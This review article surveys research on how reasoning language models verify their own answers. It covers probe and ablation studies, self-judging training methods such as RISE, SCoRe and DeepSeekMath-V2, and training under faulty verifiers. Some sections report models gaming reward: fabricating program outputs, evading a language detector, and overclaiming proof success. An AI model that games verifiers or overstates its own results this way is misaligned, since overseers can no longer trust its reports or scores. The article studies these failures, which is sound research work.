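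The team then looked for the feed-forward vectors most similar to the probes' directions. Some of the success vectors promote words such as "yes" and "correctly", and some of the failure vectors promote "failed" and "impossible". Switching off the success vectors lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to between 0.5 and 0.7 (the paper gives several figures), but "this" was still the most likely next word, so these vectors contribute to the verdict but don't determine it on their own.

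In the earlier layers, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads gave at least a tenth of their attention weight to the target's position when the model had just produced a correct result. Lee and colleagues ranked these heads by how strongly their output would activate the success vectors, then switched them off one at a time. On 300 problems that the model had originally solved and confirmed, switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to stop verification. With these heads off at each verdict, the model labelled correct solutions as wrong and kept trying combinations indefinitely, and the success vectors' activity mostly fell to near zero or below. So the heads retrieve the target, their output activates the success vectors, and the model writes "this works".

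The figure of three heads depends on how the heads are ranked, and most of the other rankings the team tried required between 8 and 17. The team describes its result as a critical component of verification, not the full circuit. The test also included only correct solutions. Without the heads, the model defaulted to "not", so the experiment shows that they are needed to recognise a match, but not that they are needed to reject a mismatch.

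Steering could produce the opposite mistake. When the target was 46, adding the success direction left the model's sum unchanged at 52 but made it write "52! Yes, we got it!" and submit that answer. Lee and colleagues give a few such examples as illustrations and did not test steering systematically.

### The same components in other models

The base model, Qwen2.5-3B, already had much of this mechanism. Given five worked examples of Countdown, it could solve puzzles in the same format, and switching off the 33 heads nearly always disrupted its verification too. The three heads from layer 17 had a weaker effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports a larger change after training on mathematics, with heads that were negligible in the base model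 becoming critical.

The evidence from a general reasoning model is less precise. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of several smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. They had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 heads (18 percent) to disrupt nearly every verification, and removing that many may well damage other abilities. Even then, after labeling a right solution as wrong, the model usually corrected itself, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of a larger verification circuit. But the heads may have been working again by then, since the team switched them off only when a verdict was due.

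### Checking arithmetic without a target

Models without reasoning training also compare numbers in a similar way. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. All four relied on what the team calls consistency heads, which compare numbers in the text. These heads can catch the error when a solution contains 5 + 8 = 13 but then gives Jane 16 apples. If 16 appears in both places, the numbers match and the heads miss the error.

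To catch that error, the model has to work out 5 + 8 itself. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models do this calculation mainly in their higher layers but check the answer in their middle layers, before the result is fully available. When the researchers fed activity from the higher layers back into the lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors.

This order of events may explain why writing out a check helps. If a model redoes the sum in its trace, the new result becomes part of the text, and attention heads in the middle layers can compare it with the old one. Neither team tested this explanation on reasoning models.

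### Reading correctness from hidden states

Most mathematics problems don't state their answers, so a model cannot check its result as it does in Countdown. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states still carry information about correctness. They cut traces from QwQ-32B and five distilled R1 models into pieces that each ended in a candidate answer. A Gemini model labeled each candidate right or wrong, and the team trained probes to predict these labels from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece.

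The table gives AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1. KnowLogic contains logic puzzles, and the other three datasets contain math problems.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but much less well from mathematics to logic. Transfer could also fail within mathematics, as in QwQ-32B, where a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K. The best result, over 0.9 on AIME for a distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen, is based on just 104 candidate answers to 25 questions.

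Accuracy makes the probes look better than they are, a problem that AUROC avoids. The Llama probe classified 80 percent of MATH candidates correctly, but about 77 percent of the candidates in its training data were right, so a classifier that always answered "right" would probably do nearly as well.

A probe trained on an ordinary Llama chat model did much worse. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that training on long reasoning traces strengthens the signal. The distilled Llama had learned from R1's traces without any reinforcement learning of its own, so the comparison doesn't show what a correctness reward contributes.

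Zhang and colleagues also used the Llama probe to stop reasoning early on MATH. When they stopped at the first candidate answer that the probe rated at least 85 percent likely to be correct, the model used 24 percent fewer tokens, and accuracy was 88.2 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for full traces. They conclude that the model encodes whether an answer is correct but doesn't fully use that information. The experiment tests only one use of it, deciding when to stop, and a reward for correctness alone does little to train a model to stop early.

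### Correctness or difficulty?

A probe can score well across many questions by recognising which questions are hard. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reported an AUROC of 0.95 for a probe on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.85 for one on a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model. They then had the Qwen model answer each question 12 times. Using the probe to choose the best attempt gave 62 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for the most common answer. At least one attempt was right on 88 percent of the questions, so a probe that separated right from wrong attempts at the same question with an AUROC near 0.95 should have come much closer to 88 percent.

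Yuan and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. In some models, the probe rated wrong attempts as significantly more likely to be errors than correct ones, but in the distilled R1 model the difference was not significant, though that test used only 14 questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states early in looped models' reasoning added little across questions after controlling for difficulty, but still helped distinguish two answers to the same question. Difficulty therefore explains part of what probes detect, but probably not all of it.

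### Does the model use the signal?

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because none of their four attempts to exploit it improved accuracy much. Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Blending in hidden states from a correct attempt lowered accuracy, to zero in one setting, but this test is crude because those states also carry everything else about that attempt. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) had more success copying the hidden states of single tokens from a reasoning trace into a run that answered directly. This often produced the correct answer, even when the original trace had failed.

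In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly for correctness directions in a model with only 3 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on a version of Countdown with explicit backtracking. By the end of the trace, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94, but steering along the directions they found did not consistently help. In one of the best settings, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. *COMPASS* (2026) argues that many heads encode correctness but only a few pass it on to the output, so steering may fail when it targets the wrong heads. However, Nwadike and colleagues had tried many sets of heads, including all of them at once.

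These null results show that adding a correctness signal doesn't make reasoning correct, but they don't show whether the model uses the signal to check its answers. In Lee and colleagues' examples, pushing the hidden state towards "success" made the model accept 52 as 46 without changing the sum. A direct test is to suppress the signal after a right answer and see whether the model keeps looking, as Lee and colleagues did with their ablation in Countdown.

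### Directions that produce reflection

Other studies look for what triggers a check, regardless of its result. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with the version DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. On MATH-500, the original model reflected in 0.6 percent of its answers. When the researchers gave it the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6 percent of cases, while the fine-tuned model did so in nearly all. This shows that the original model can continue a reflective trace, although part of the increase may come from imitating the style of the text it was given.

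Zhu and colleagues then computed a reflection direction from the hidden states just before "wait", compared with the same tokens where no reflection followed. Strengthening or weakening it changed both accuracy and length on MATH-500:

| Model | Normal | Reflection strengthened | Reflection weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 84.1%, 4,755 tokens | 87.4%, 9,458 tokens | 83.2%, 3,716 tokens |
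| Distilled R1, 7B | 92.7%, 3,585 tokens | 93.5%, 8,959 tokens | 91.2%, 2,439 tokens |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44.8%, 1,294 tokens | 56.8%, 2,671 tokens | not reported |

Longer answers alone don't explain the gain in the smallest model. Appending "Wait" made the traces even longer, at 10,122 tokens, but accuracy was only 85.5 percent. The direction also transferred between subjects. When Zhu and colleagues derived it from graduate-level science questions and applied it to MATH-500, the two distilled models reached 86.4 and 93.0 percent, close to the results in the table.

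The scores on the science questions themselves are harder to interpret. The smallest model started at 14.0 percent on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25 percent, so many of its answers were probably incomplete or unreadable. Its rise to 18.9 percent may be partly due to more usable answers.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied where a backtracking direction comes from. They ran traces from a distilled R1 model through its base, Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged the base model's hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with one computed from the distilled model itself, where 1 means identical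 and unrelated directions would score near 0.

So the base model already represented something that the distilled model uses to start backtracking, and fine-tuning connected it to that behaviour. The direction doesn't simply raise the probability of "wait". It is unclear what it represents, because it is active through much of the trace and predicts backtracking poorly. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several triggers. Their steering tests counted words, and even random noise made "wait" somewhat more common, so the evidence is more about what starts a revision than whether the revision is good.

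### Reconsidering an answer that is already settled

A model may write "wait" while its answer is still undecided, or long after it has settled on one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. At each point in a trace, a probe predicted which option the model would finally choose. The team also cut traces short to force an answer, and had a Gemini model judge whether the text so far had indicated one. The probe's confidence serves as a measure of the model's internal belief about which option it will choose, not about whether that option is right.

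On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers often gave the final choice well before the text did. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the text all started near chance and improved at similar rates, especially in R1. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 favoured its final option with over 90 percent confidence from the start, but still went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe's prediction was initially the answer for Python 2, then changed as the trace reached the difference between the versions.

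To see whether written reconsideration follows this belief, Boppana and colleagues selected the 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking together occurred in 2.0 percent of the steps in these traces, compared with 4.5 percent in the others. The abstract overstates this result when it says such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. If all the traces were equally long, about a quarter of these moments would occur in the traces where confidence stayed high.

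The timing of written reconsiderations is less consistent. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in belief as elsewhere, which suggests that the text followed the change. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come first. The results also changed with the number of steps in the window. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" before the jump in the answer's probability, which usually extends or revises the reasoning, from one after it, which usually rechecks a result.

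### From a mechanism to a standard

Whether the Countdown model writes "this works" depends on a comparison with the target, and the model stops confirming right answers when that comparison fails. For this model and task, this rules out the weakest version of the imitation account, in which the model only produces text that looks like a check.

The model could be comparing its result with the target either to check the question's condition or to predict the verifier's decision, because the verifier scored answers against the same number. The comparison also covers only part of the question, which allows each number to be used only once. In the puzzle with 3, 87 and 38, the model tried 38 + 38 − 3, which uses 38 twice. If the result had been 46, the target, the match would have been enough for the model to write "this works", unless another mechanism, which Lee and colleagues did not look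 for, enforces the rule.

Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check. Lee and colleagues distinguish checks against something in the text from checks that rely on general knowledge, such as whether a theorem applies to the case at hand. They speculate that both kinds use similar regions of the network's hidden states, but they tested only the first. For the second kind, probes can often detect a signal related to correctness, but the studies have not traced that signal from its source to a decision to accept or revise an answer.

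## What changes when a model is trained to judge its own answers?

Under plain RLVR, a model that gives a wrong answer gets the same reward whether it judges that answer right or wrong. Some newer methods have the model judge its own answer during training and reward the judgement as well as the answer. *FABSVer* (2026) describes this joint training as the typical way to develop self-verification.

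### Two rewards from one answer key

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RISE, a method that trains a model to solve problems and judge its own solutions. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and an external verifier scores them. A right answer in the required box gets 1, a wrong one gets −0.5, and a missing box gets −1. RISE then puts some of these solutions into new prompts with the problem and the scoring rules, but not the correct answer. The model writes a short critique and predicts the score. The verifier compares the prediction with the score it gave earlier and rewards the critique on the same scale. A single PPO update uses both the solutions and the critiques.

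Suppose the model answers 398 to 17 × 24, and the verifier gives that solution −0.5. When the model later judges the solution, it earns 1 for predicting −0.5 and loses 0.5 for predicting 1.

The team trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset. For comparison, it also trained copies of the models by zero-RL, with the same settings but no verdicts. The first two columns of figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the approximate score of a judge that calls every solution wrong.

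| Model | Problems solved | Correct verdicts on own solutions | Always answering "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, 1.5B | 24.0% | 26.8% | 76.0% |
| RISE, 1.5B | 24.4% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| Zero-RL, 3B | 32.5% | 35.8% | 67.5% |
| RISE, 3B | 33.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| Zero-RL, 7B | 41.7% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| RISE, 7B | 42.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

A judge that approved every solution would have an accuracy equal to the share of problems solved. The zero-RL models were only 3 to 5 points more accurate than that. They probably approved most of their wrong answers, although some of their verdicts may have failed because they contained no usable score.

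The smallest model's score rose from 26.8 to 74.5 percent, but a judge that rejected everything would have scored slightly higher. The two larger models beat that judge by 8 and 12 points. On MATH, the source of the training problems, all three clearly beat a judge that always gave the same verdict. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, all three scored about 17 points below a judge that rejected everything. RISE therefore taught the models some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, mostly on problems close to the training set, and also made them much more likely to reject answers.

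Problem-solving scores improved by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. When the model answered each question four times and weighted the votes by its own judgements of those answers, it scored 1.9 points higher than with ordinary majority voting at 7 billion parameters, and 0.2 points higher at 3 billion.

In Liu and colleagues' main runs, the model wrote one critique for every eight solutions. When they raised this ratio, up to one critique per solution, verdict accuracy kept improving, while solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose again. In another test, the model was trained to judge solutions from a finished zero-RL model instead of its own latest ones. Solving accuracy stayed about the same, but verdict accuracy dropped significantly. A model's typical errors change as it trains, so practice on another model's errors prepares it less well for judging its own.

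The evidence that RISE improved checking inside ordinary traces is weaker. Words such as "verify" and "recheck" appeared in 6.5 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions after RISE, compared with 5.5 percent after zero-RL. The average accuracy of solutions with these words was 26.7 percent after zero-RL and 33.2 percent after RISE. But nearly all of that difference comes from one small competition set, where the percentages are consistent with 2 correct solutions out of 23 after zero-RL and 10 out of 26 after RISE.

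### Rewarding only the verdict

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three Qwen2.5 chat models only for correctly judging their own solutions to problems, not for solving them. The models still solved problems at every step, and the external verifier still labelled the solutions. Separate copies of the models trained only on solving, also for 1,000 steps.

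The team discarded problems that the model got wrong every time and filled each batch with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Giving every solution the same verdict therefore earned only half the available rewards, which removes the shortcut that complicates the RISE results.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens |
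| 3B | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens |
| 7B | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens |

The percentages are average problem-solving accuracies on six benchmarks. Models never rewarded for right answers solved about as many problems as models rewarded only for right answers, and used 26 to 76 percent as many tokens.

Some of this parity arises because training to solve problems evidently added little on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues measured the untrained 7-billion-parameter chat model at 73.8 percent, while Chen and colleagues' copy of it scored 70.9 percent after training to solve, though the two teams' test settings differed. This training helped more on some competition problems, such as the 2025 AIME, where the model reached 18.1 percent after training to solve and 11.7 percent after training to judge.

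Training a model to judge answers can also teach it to solve problems. A solution labelled right reveals the right answer, and a model that reworks a problem in order to judge a solution gets practice in solving. Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, that the model learns to recognise when its current solution is likely to be wrong and stops making checks that change nothing. That would also explain the shorter traces. But training a model to solve problems can itself lengthen its traces, so some of the difference may be due to longer traces in the comparison models.

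The reverse effect was much weaker. In the 1.5-billion model, training to solve did not make the model better at judging its own solutions to the same kind of problem. Chen and colleagues then had all the models judge solutions by a different one, a 7-billion Qwen model distilled from R1:

| Judge | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
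| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models of every size tested that were trained to judge their own answers also got better at judging another model's solutions. At 7 billion parameters, however, training to solve problems improved judging nearly as much. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models, so the claim that practice at solving does not teach judging may hold only for small models.

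Another experiment tested error correction without asking the models for a verdict. GPT-4.1 rewrote the beginnings of traces for 1,545 problems to insert mistakes, and each model continued from there. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained to judge reached the right answer significantly more often, while the model trained to solve did so only marginally more often.

Combining the two rewards worked best for two of the three models. Alternating between periods of solving and judging averaged 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 percent, from the smallest model to the largest. Mixing both tasks into every update averaged 21.1, 28.5 and 37.2 percent.

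Meituan, where three of Chen's co-authors work, used a related method to train its 560-billion-parameter LongCat model after finding that models that solve problems well can still be bad at judging their own answers. It introduced judging only when progress in solving stalled, and focused it on hard cases. It also gave the judging reward more or less weight depending on the quality of the solution being judged. Otherwise, a model could make judging easy by writing obviously bad solutions. Meituan reports that the method sped up training and improved solving, but gives no results from training without it, so the size of the benefit at this scale is unknown.

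### Rewarding an improved second answer

An earlier method, SCoRe, rewarded the model's revised answer rather than its judgment of the first answer. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) applied it to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answered a MATH problem, then was told that there might be an error and to correct any it found. Before training, revising lowered its accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 percent.

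The team first tried fine-tuning the model on examples of its own successful corrections. Accuracy still fell when the model reviewed its answers, from 55.4 to 41.2 percent. Every example changed a wrong answer, so none showed the model when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right prevented most of the drop, but second answers were then only 0.4 points more accurate than first answers. In another version, the team paired wrong solutions with separate right ones. When they added examples of right answers staying right to this version, the model's revisions never changed whether an answer was right.

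Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The first is a mismatch between the errors in the training examples and the errors the model makes after training. As fine-tuning went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old first answers but worse at correcting its new ones. The second is collapse into trivial revision. A model that can earn the full reward by repeating a good first answer doesn't have to learn correction. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer fixed the mismatch but not the collapse. It improved both answers without widening the gap between them.

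SCoRe counters the collapse in two stages. In the first, it rewards only the second answer and penalises any move of the first answer away from the original model's behaviour. The model therefore cannot succeed by improving its first answer and copying it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the bonus. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer adds 2, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and leaving the result unchanged adds nothing. In principle, this could encourage wrong first answers, because a wrong answer followed by a right one would score 3 in total, while two right answers would score 2. That does not seem to have happened, since the share of right first answers was 60.0 percent both with and without the bonus.

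| Training | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The second row is the closest to ordinary RLVR. It produced the best first answers, but accuracy still fell when the model reviewed them.

Most of SCoRe's improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Before SCoRe training, the model corrected wrong answers on 4.6 percent of all problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8 percent. After training, the figures were 5.8 and 1.4 percent. By Reitich's formula, a review lowers accuracy when first-answer accuracy is above a certain threshold, and training raised that threshold from about 24 to about 86 percent.

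A model can be good at repairing other models' work without being good at repairing its own. In programming, a Gemini model fine-tuned on paired solutions repaired 59.8 percent of another model's faulty programs, almost as many as the 60.6 percent repaired by a model trained with SCoRe. When each model reviewed its own programs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2.

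### Judging proofs without an answer key

A proof has no final answer that a program can compare with a key, so DeepSeek trained a language model as the external verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier wrote an analysis and a score s′, and received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematician's score.

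The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaw it reported. The experts therefore also rated the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used their ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of the verifier's scores. These quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are not independent evidence that the analyses improved. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) describes a related verifier for images that gives its reasons as boxes, points and lines, which fixed rules can check.

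DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs. When it had to write and judge a proof in one response, the model tended to claim success even when the external verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek added a reward for honest self-assessment:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-analysis)

The whole sum counts only if the response has the required format. The verifier supplies the proof score and rates the self-analysis.

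| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | up to 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | up to 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | up to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | up to 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure thus earns something, but never as much as a correct proof. The best strategy is to find and repair flaws before answering.

According to expert graders, the finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It generated many proofs for each problem, judged each proof 64 times and revised the best. In a separate test, the proofs it scored highest were much better than average. DeepSeek's verifier graded that test, so the result reflects agreement between two closely related models as well as good judgement.

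DeepSeek did not report results without the reward for self-assessment. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely followed DeepSeek's reward design when training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but set the weight of the self-assessment to zero. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It still relied heavily on judging, which two versions of the model did in separate passes. One version had trained only on writing proofs. The other had learned from another model's examples, most of which were judgements of proofs or of other judgements.

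Moshkov and colleagues tested these judges on 300 proofs, using three frontier models from other companies as the standard. Each version judged a proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight verdicts were favourable.

| Version | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Trained to write proofs | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned on proofs and judgements | 4.5% | 69.1% |

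Both kinds of training made the model much stricter, but did not clearly make it better at telling right proofs from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′), the signal detection measure of that ability, works out at about 1.2 for the original model, 0.8 after training on proofs and 1.2 after fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the team chose the 300 proofs partly by the two trained versions' own scores. The system still needed strictness, because accepting a wrong proof ended the search on that problem, while rejecting a right one only delayed it. The two trained versions also made different mistakes. The version trained on proofs rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the fine-tuned version accepted.

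### What the verdicts show about the standard

In all these methods, a label from outside teaches the model what to approve. This supports the imitation reading, and DeepSeek describes its aim in similar terms, as teaching the model to "evaluate proofs as the verifier does". Its prompt even includes the grading rules. (Without an outside label, verdicts can collapse into approving almost everything, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes.)

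A model trained by imitation may still learn to check answers. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model learns to imitate the judgements of a copy of itself that can see a reference solution. The learner can't see the reference, so it has to either find the flaws in the attempt, which would be a real check, or pick up on features that tend to accompany them.

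When a model gets better at judging its own mathematics answers, it may have learned to judge correctness or to predict the answer key's verdict. Both almost always lead to the same judgment, because the answer key is almost always right. Improvement at choosing the best of several attempts is ambiguous for the same reason.

If a model also gets better at judging other models' solutions, it has not only learned what its own failures look like, which rules out one narrow kind of imitation. Chen and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model gained nearly 17 points when judging solutions from a model it had not trained on. They do not report how many of those solutions were right, so part of the gain could come from the model becoming stricter or more lenient. RISE's poor results on Minerva also show that learned verification may not transfer far, even within mathematics and science.

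The inserted errors give stronger evidence. The model trained to judge recovered more often from errors in unfinished solutions, even though it was not asked for a score. A model that had only learned to score complete solutions would not be expected to improve at this. The trained model must have learned something it could use while solving, such as reworking a step and comparing the results. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a learned verdict is only text that looks like a check. However, the model could still be predicting, partway through a solution, what the answer key would accept.

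Checking the reasons behind a verdict can further distinguish the readings, because a model can reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 expert-annotated proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 percent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 percent when its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 percentage points. Skill at writing proofs was also a poor guide to skill at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote more successful undergraduate-level proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but rejected only 37.9 percent of invalid proofs, compared with 70.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

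Cases in which the label is wrong would be even more informative. They are rare when the label comes from an answer key, but proofs provide some. At the 2026 IMO, Moshkov and colleagues' judges gave the system a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, on each of which the official graders gave one point. The three outside models made the same mistake when they graded the proofs afterwards, so NVIDIA's training alone can't explain it. A model could make this mistake by copying a flawed grader or by applying its own standard and missing the same gap.

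## What does a model learn when the external verifier is wrong or missing?

As long as the external verifier is right, a model that learns to satisfy it gives the same answers as one that learns to be correct. Their answers can differ when the verifier makes mistakes, because a wrong answer may then earn the reward, or when developers remove the verifier and let the model supply its own reward.

Verifiers make mistakes fairly often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Language models that act as verifiers more often err by accepting wrong answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote correct mathematics answers in equivalent forms and tested four widely used verifiers on them. The verifiers accepted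 between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers, and many rejections were caused only by a trailing full stop or a line break.

### Errors a model can exploit

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random verifier errors from systematic ones. Random errors are unrelated to anything in the response except whether the answer is right. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or a particular word, so a model can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

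Random errors mostly slow learning. Their effect depends on

J = (chance that a right answer earns the reward) − (chance that a wrong answer earns it)

If a verifier reverses 40 percent of its verdicts, right answers earn the reward 60 percent of the time and wrong ones 40 percent, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.2. Training still favors right answers, but more weakly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent under correct rewards. Other models tolerate less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

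Systematic errors can do far more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, and built deliberate faults into the verifier. With a correct verifier, accuracy reached 85.6 percent. When the verifier also accepted every response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

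The effects differed because each word came with a different way of answering. Responses that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while those with "python" contained a program followed by an invented output, since nothing ran the code. One "python" response gave about −33.05 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses with the word would have had under a correct verifier. If it is negative and the word is already common, rewarding the word reinforces a method that gets sums wrong. If the word is rare at the start, a negative conditional advantage usually makes it rarer still, and the verifier's fault does little harm.

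The number of verifier errors therefore doesn't reliably predict how much they harm training. In another run, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. They then halved the range by accepting near misses on only one side. The verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the model ended up worse, apparently because it learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

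Wrong rejections had milder effects. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that misled the language detector. Both models still became more accurate at arithmetic, but later.

### A verifier that accepts answers off by one

One of the four verifiers in Xin's audit accepts any number within 0.01 percent of the reference answer. It accepted all off-by-one answers when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected them all when it was smaller. The other three verifiers rejected all off-by-one answers. Xin did not train a model with this verifier, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate how such training might affect a model's checking.

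Suppose a model must count the whole numbers from 2,500 to 14,999, including both ends. The correct answer is 14,999 − 2,500 + 1 = 12,500, but a faulty verifier also accepts 12,499, the result of leaving out the + 1. In a group of eight attempts, two are right, three are one short and three are wrong in other ways. The attempts that are one short would have an advantage of −0.58 under a correct verifier, but they have +0.77 under the faulty one, the same as the right attempts.

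Now suppose some traces contain a check. The model tests its method on a short range, from 3 to 5, where subtraction gives 2 but there are 3 numbers, and adds the missing 1 to its answer. Out of 1,000 attempts, the check corrects 200 answers that were one short. It also introduces errors into 20 others, of which 10 had been correct and 10 had been one short.

| | Without the check | With the check |
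|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 490 |
| One short | 400 | 190 |
| Wrong by more than one | 300 | 320 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 49% |
| Share that earns the reward | 70% | 68% |

The check raises accuracy by 19 points but lowers the reward by 2. Traces that contain it have a negative average advantage, so training makes the model use the check less often.

On questions with answers below 10,000, the model is rewarded whenever the same check of the ends of a range corrects its answer. Depending on the mix, a model trained on both kinds of question might keep or lose the check on all of them. It might also learn to check the ends of a range only when the answer is small. That would be a clear sign that the model was following the verifier, because the mathematics is the same above and below 10,000.

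### What training cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the general case of a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones, called hacks. If G is the probability that the model gives a right answer and H the probability that it gives a hack, the expected reward is G + H. When G falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and H rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the reward rises from 0.70 to 0.80 even though the model has become worse.

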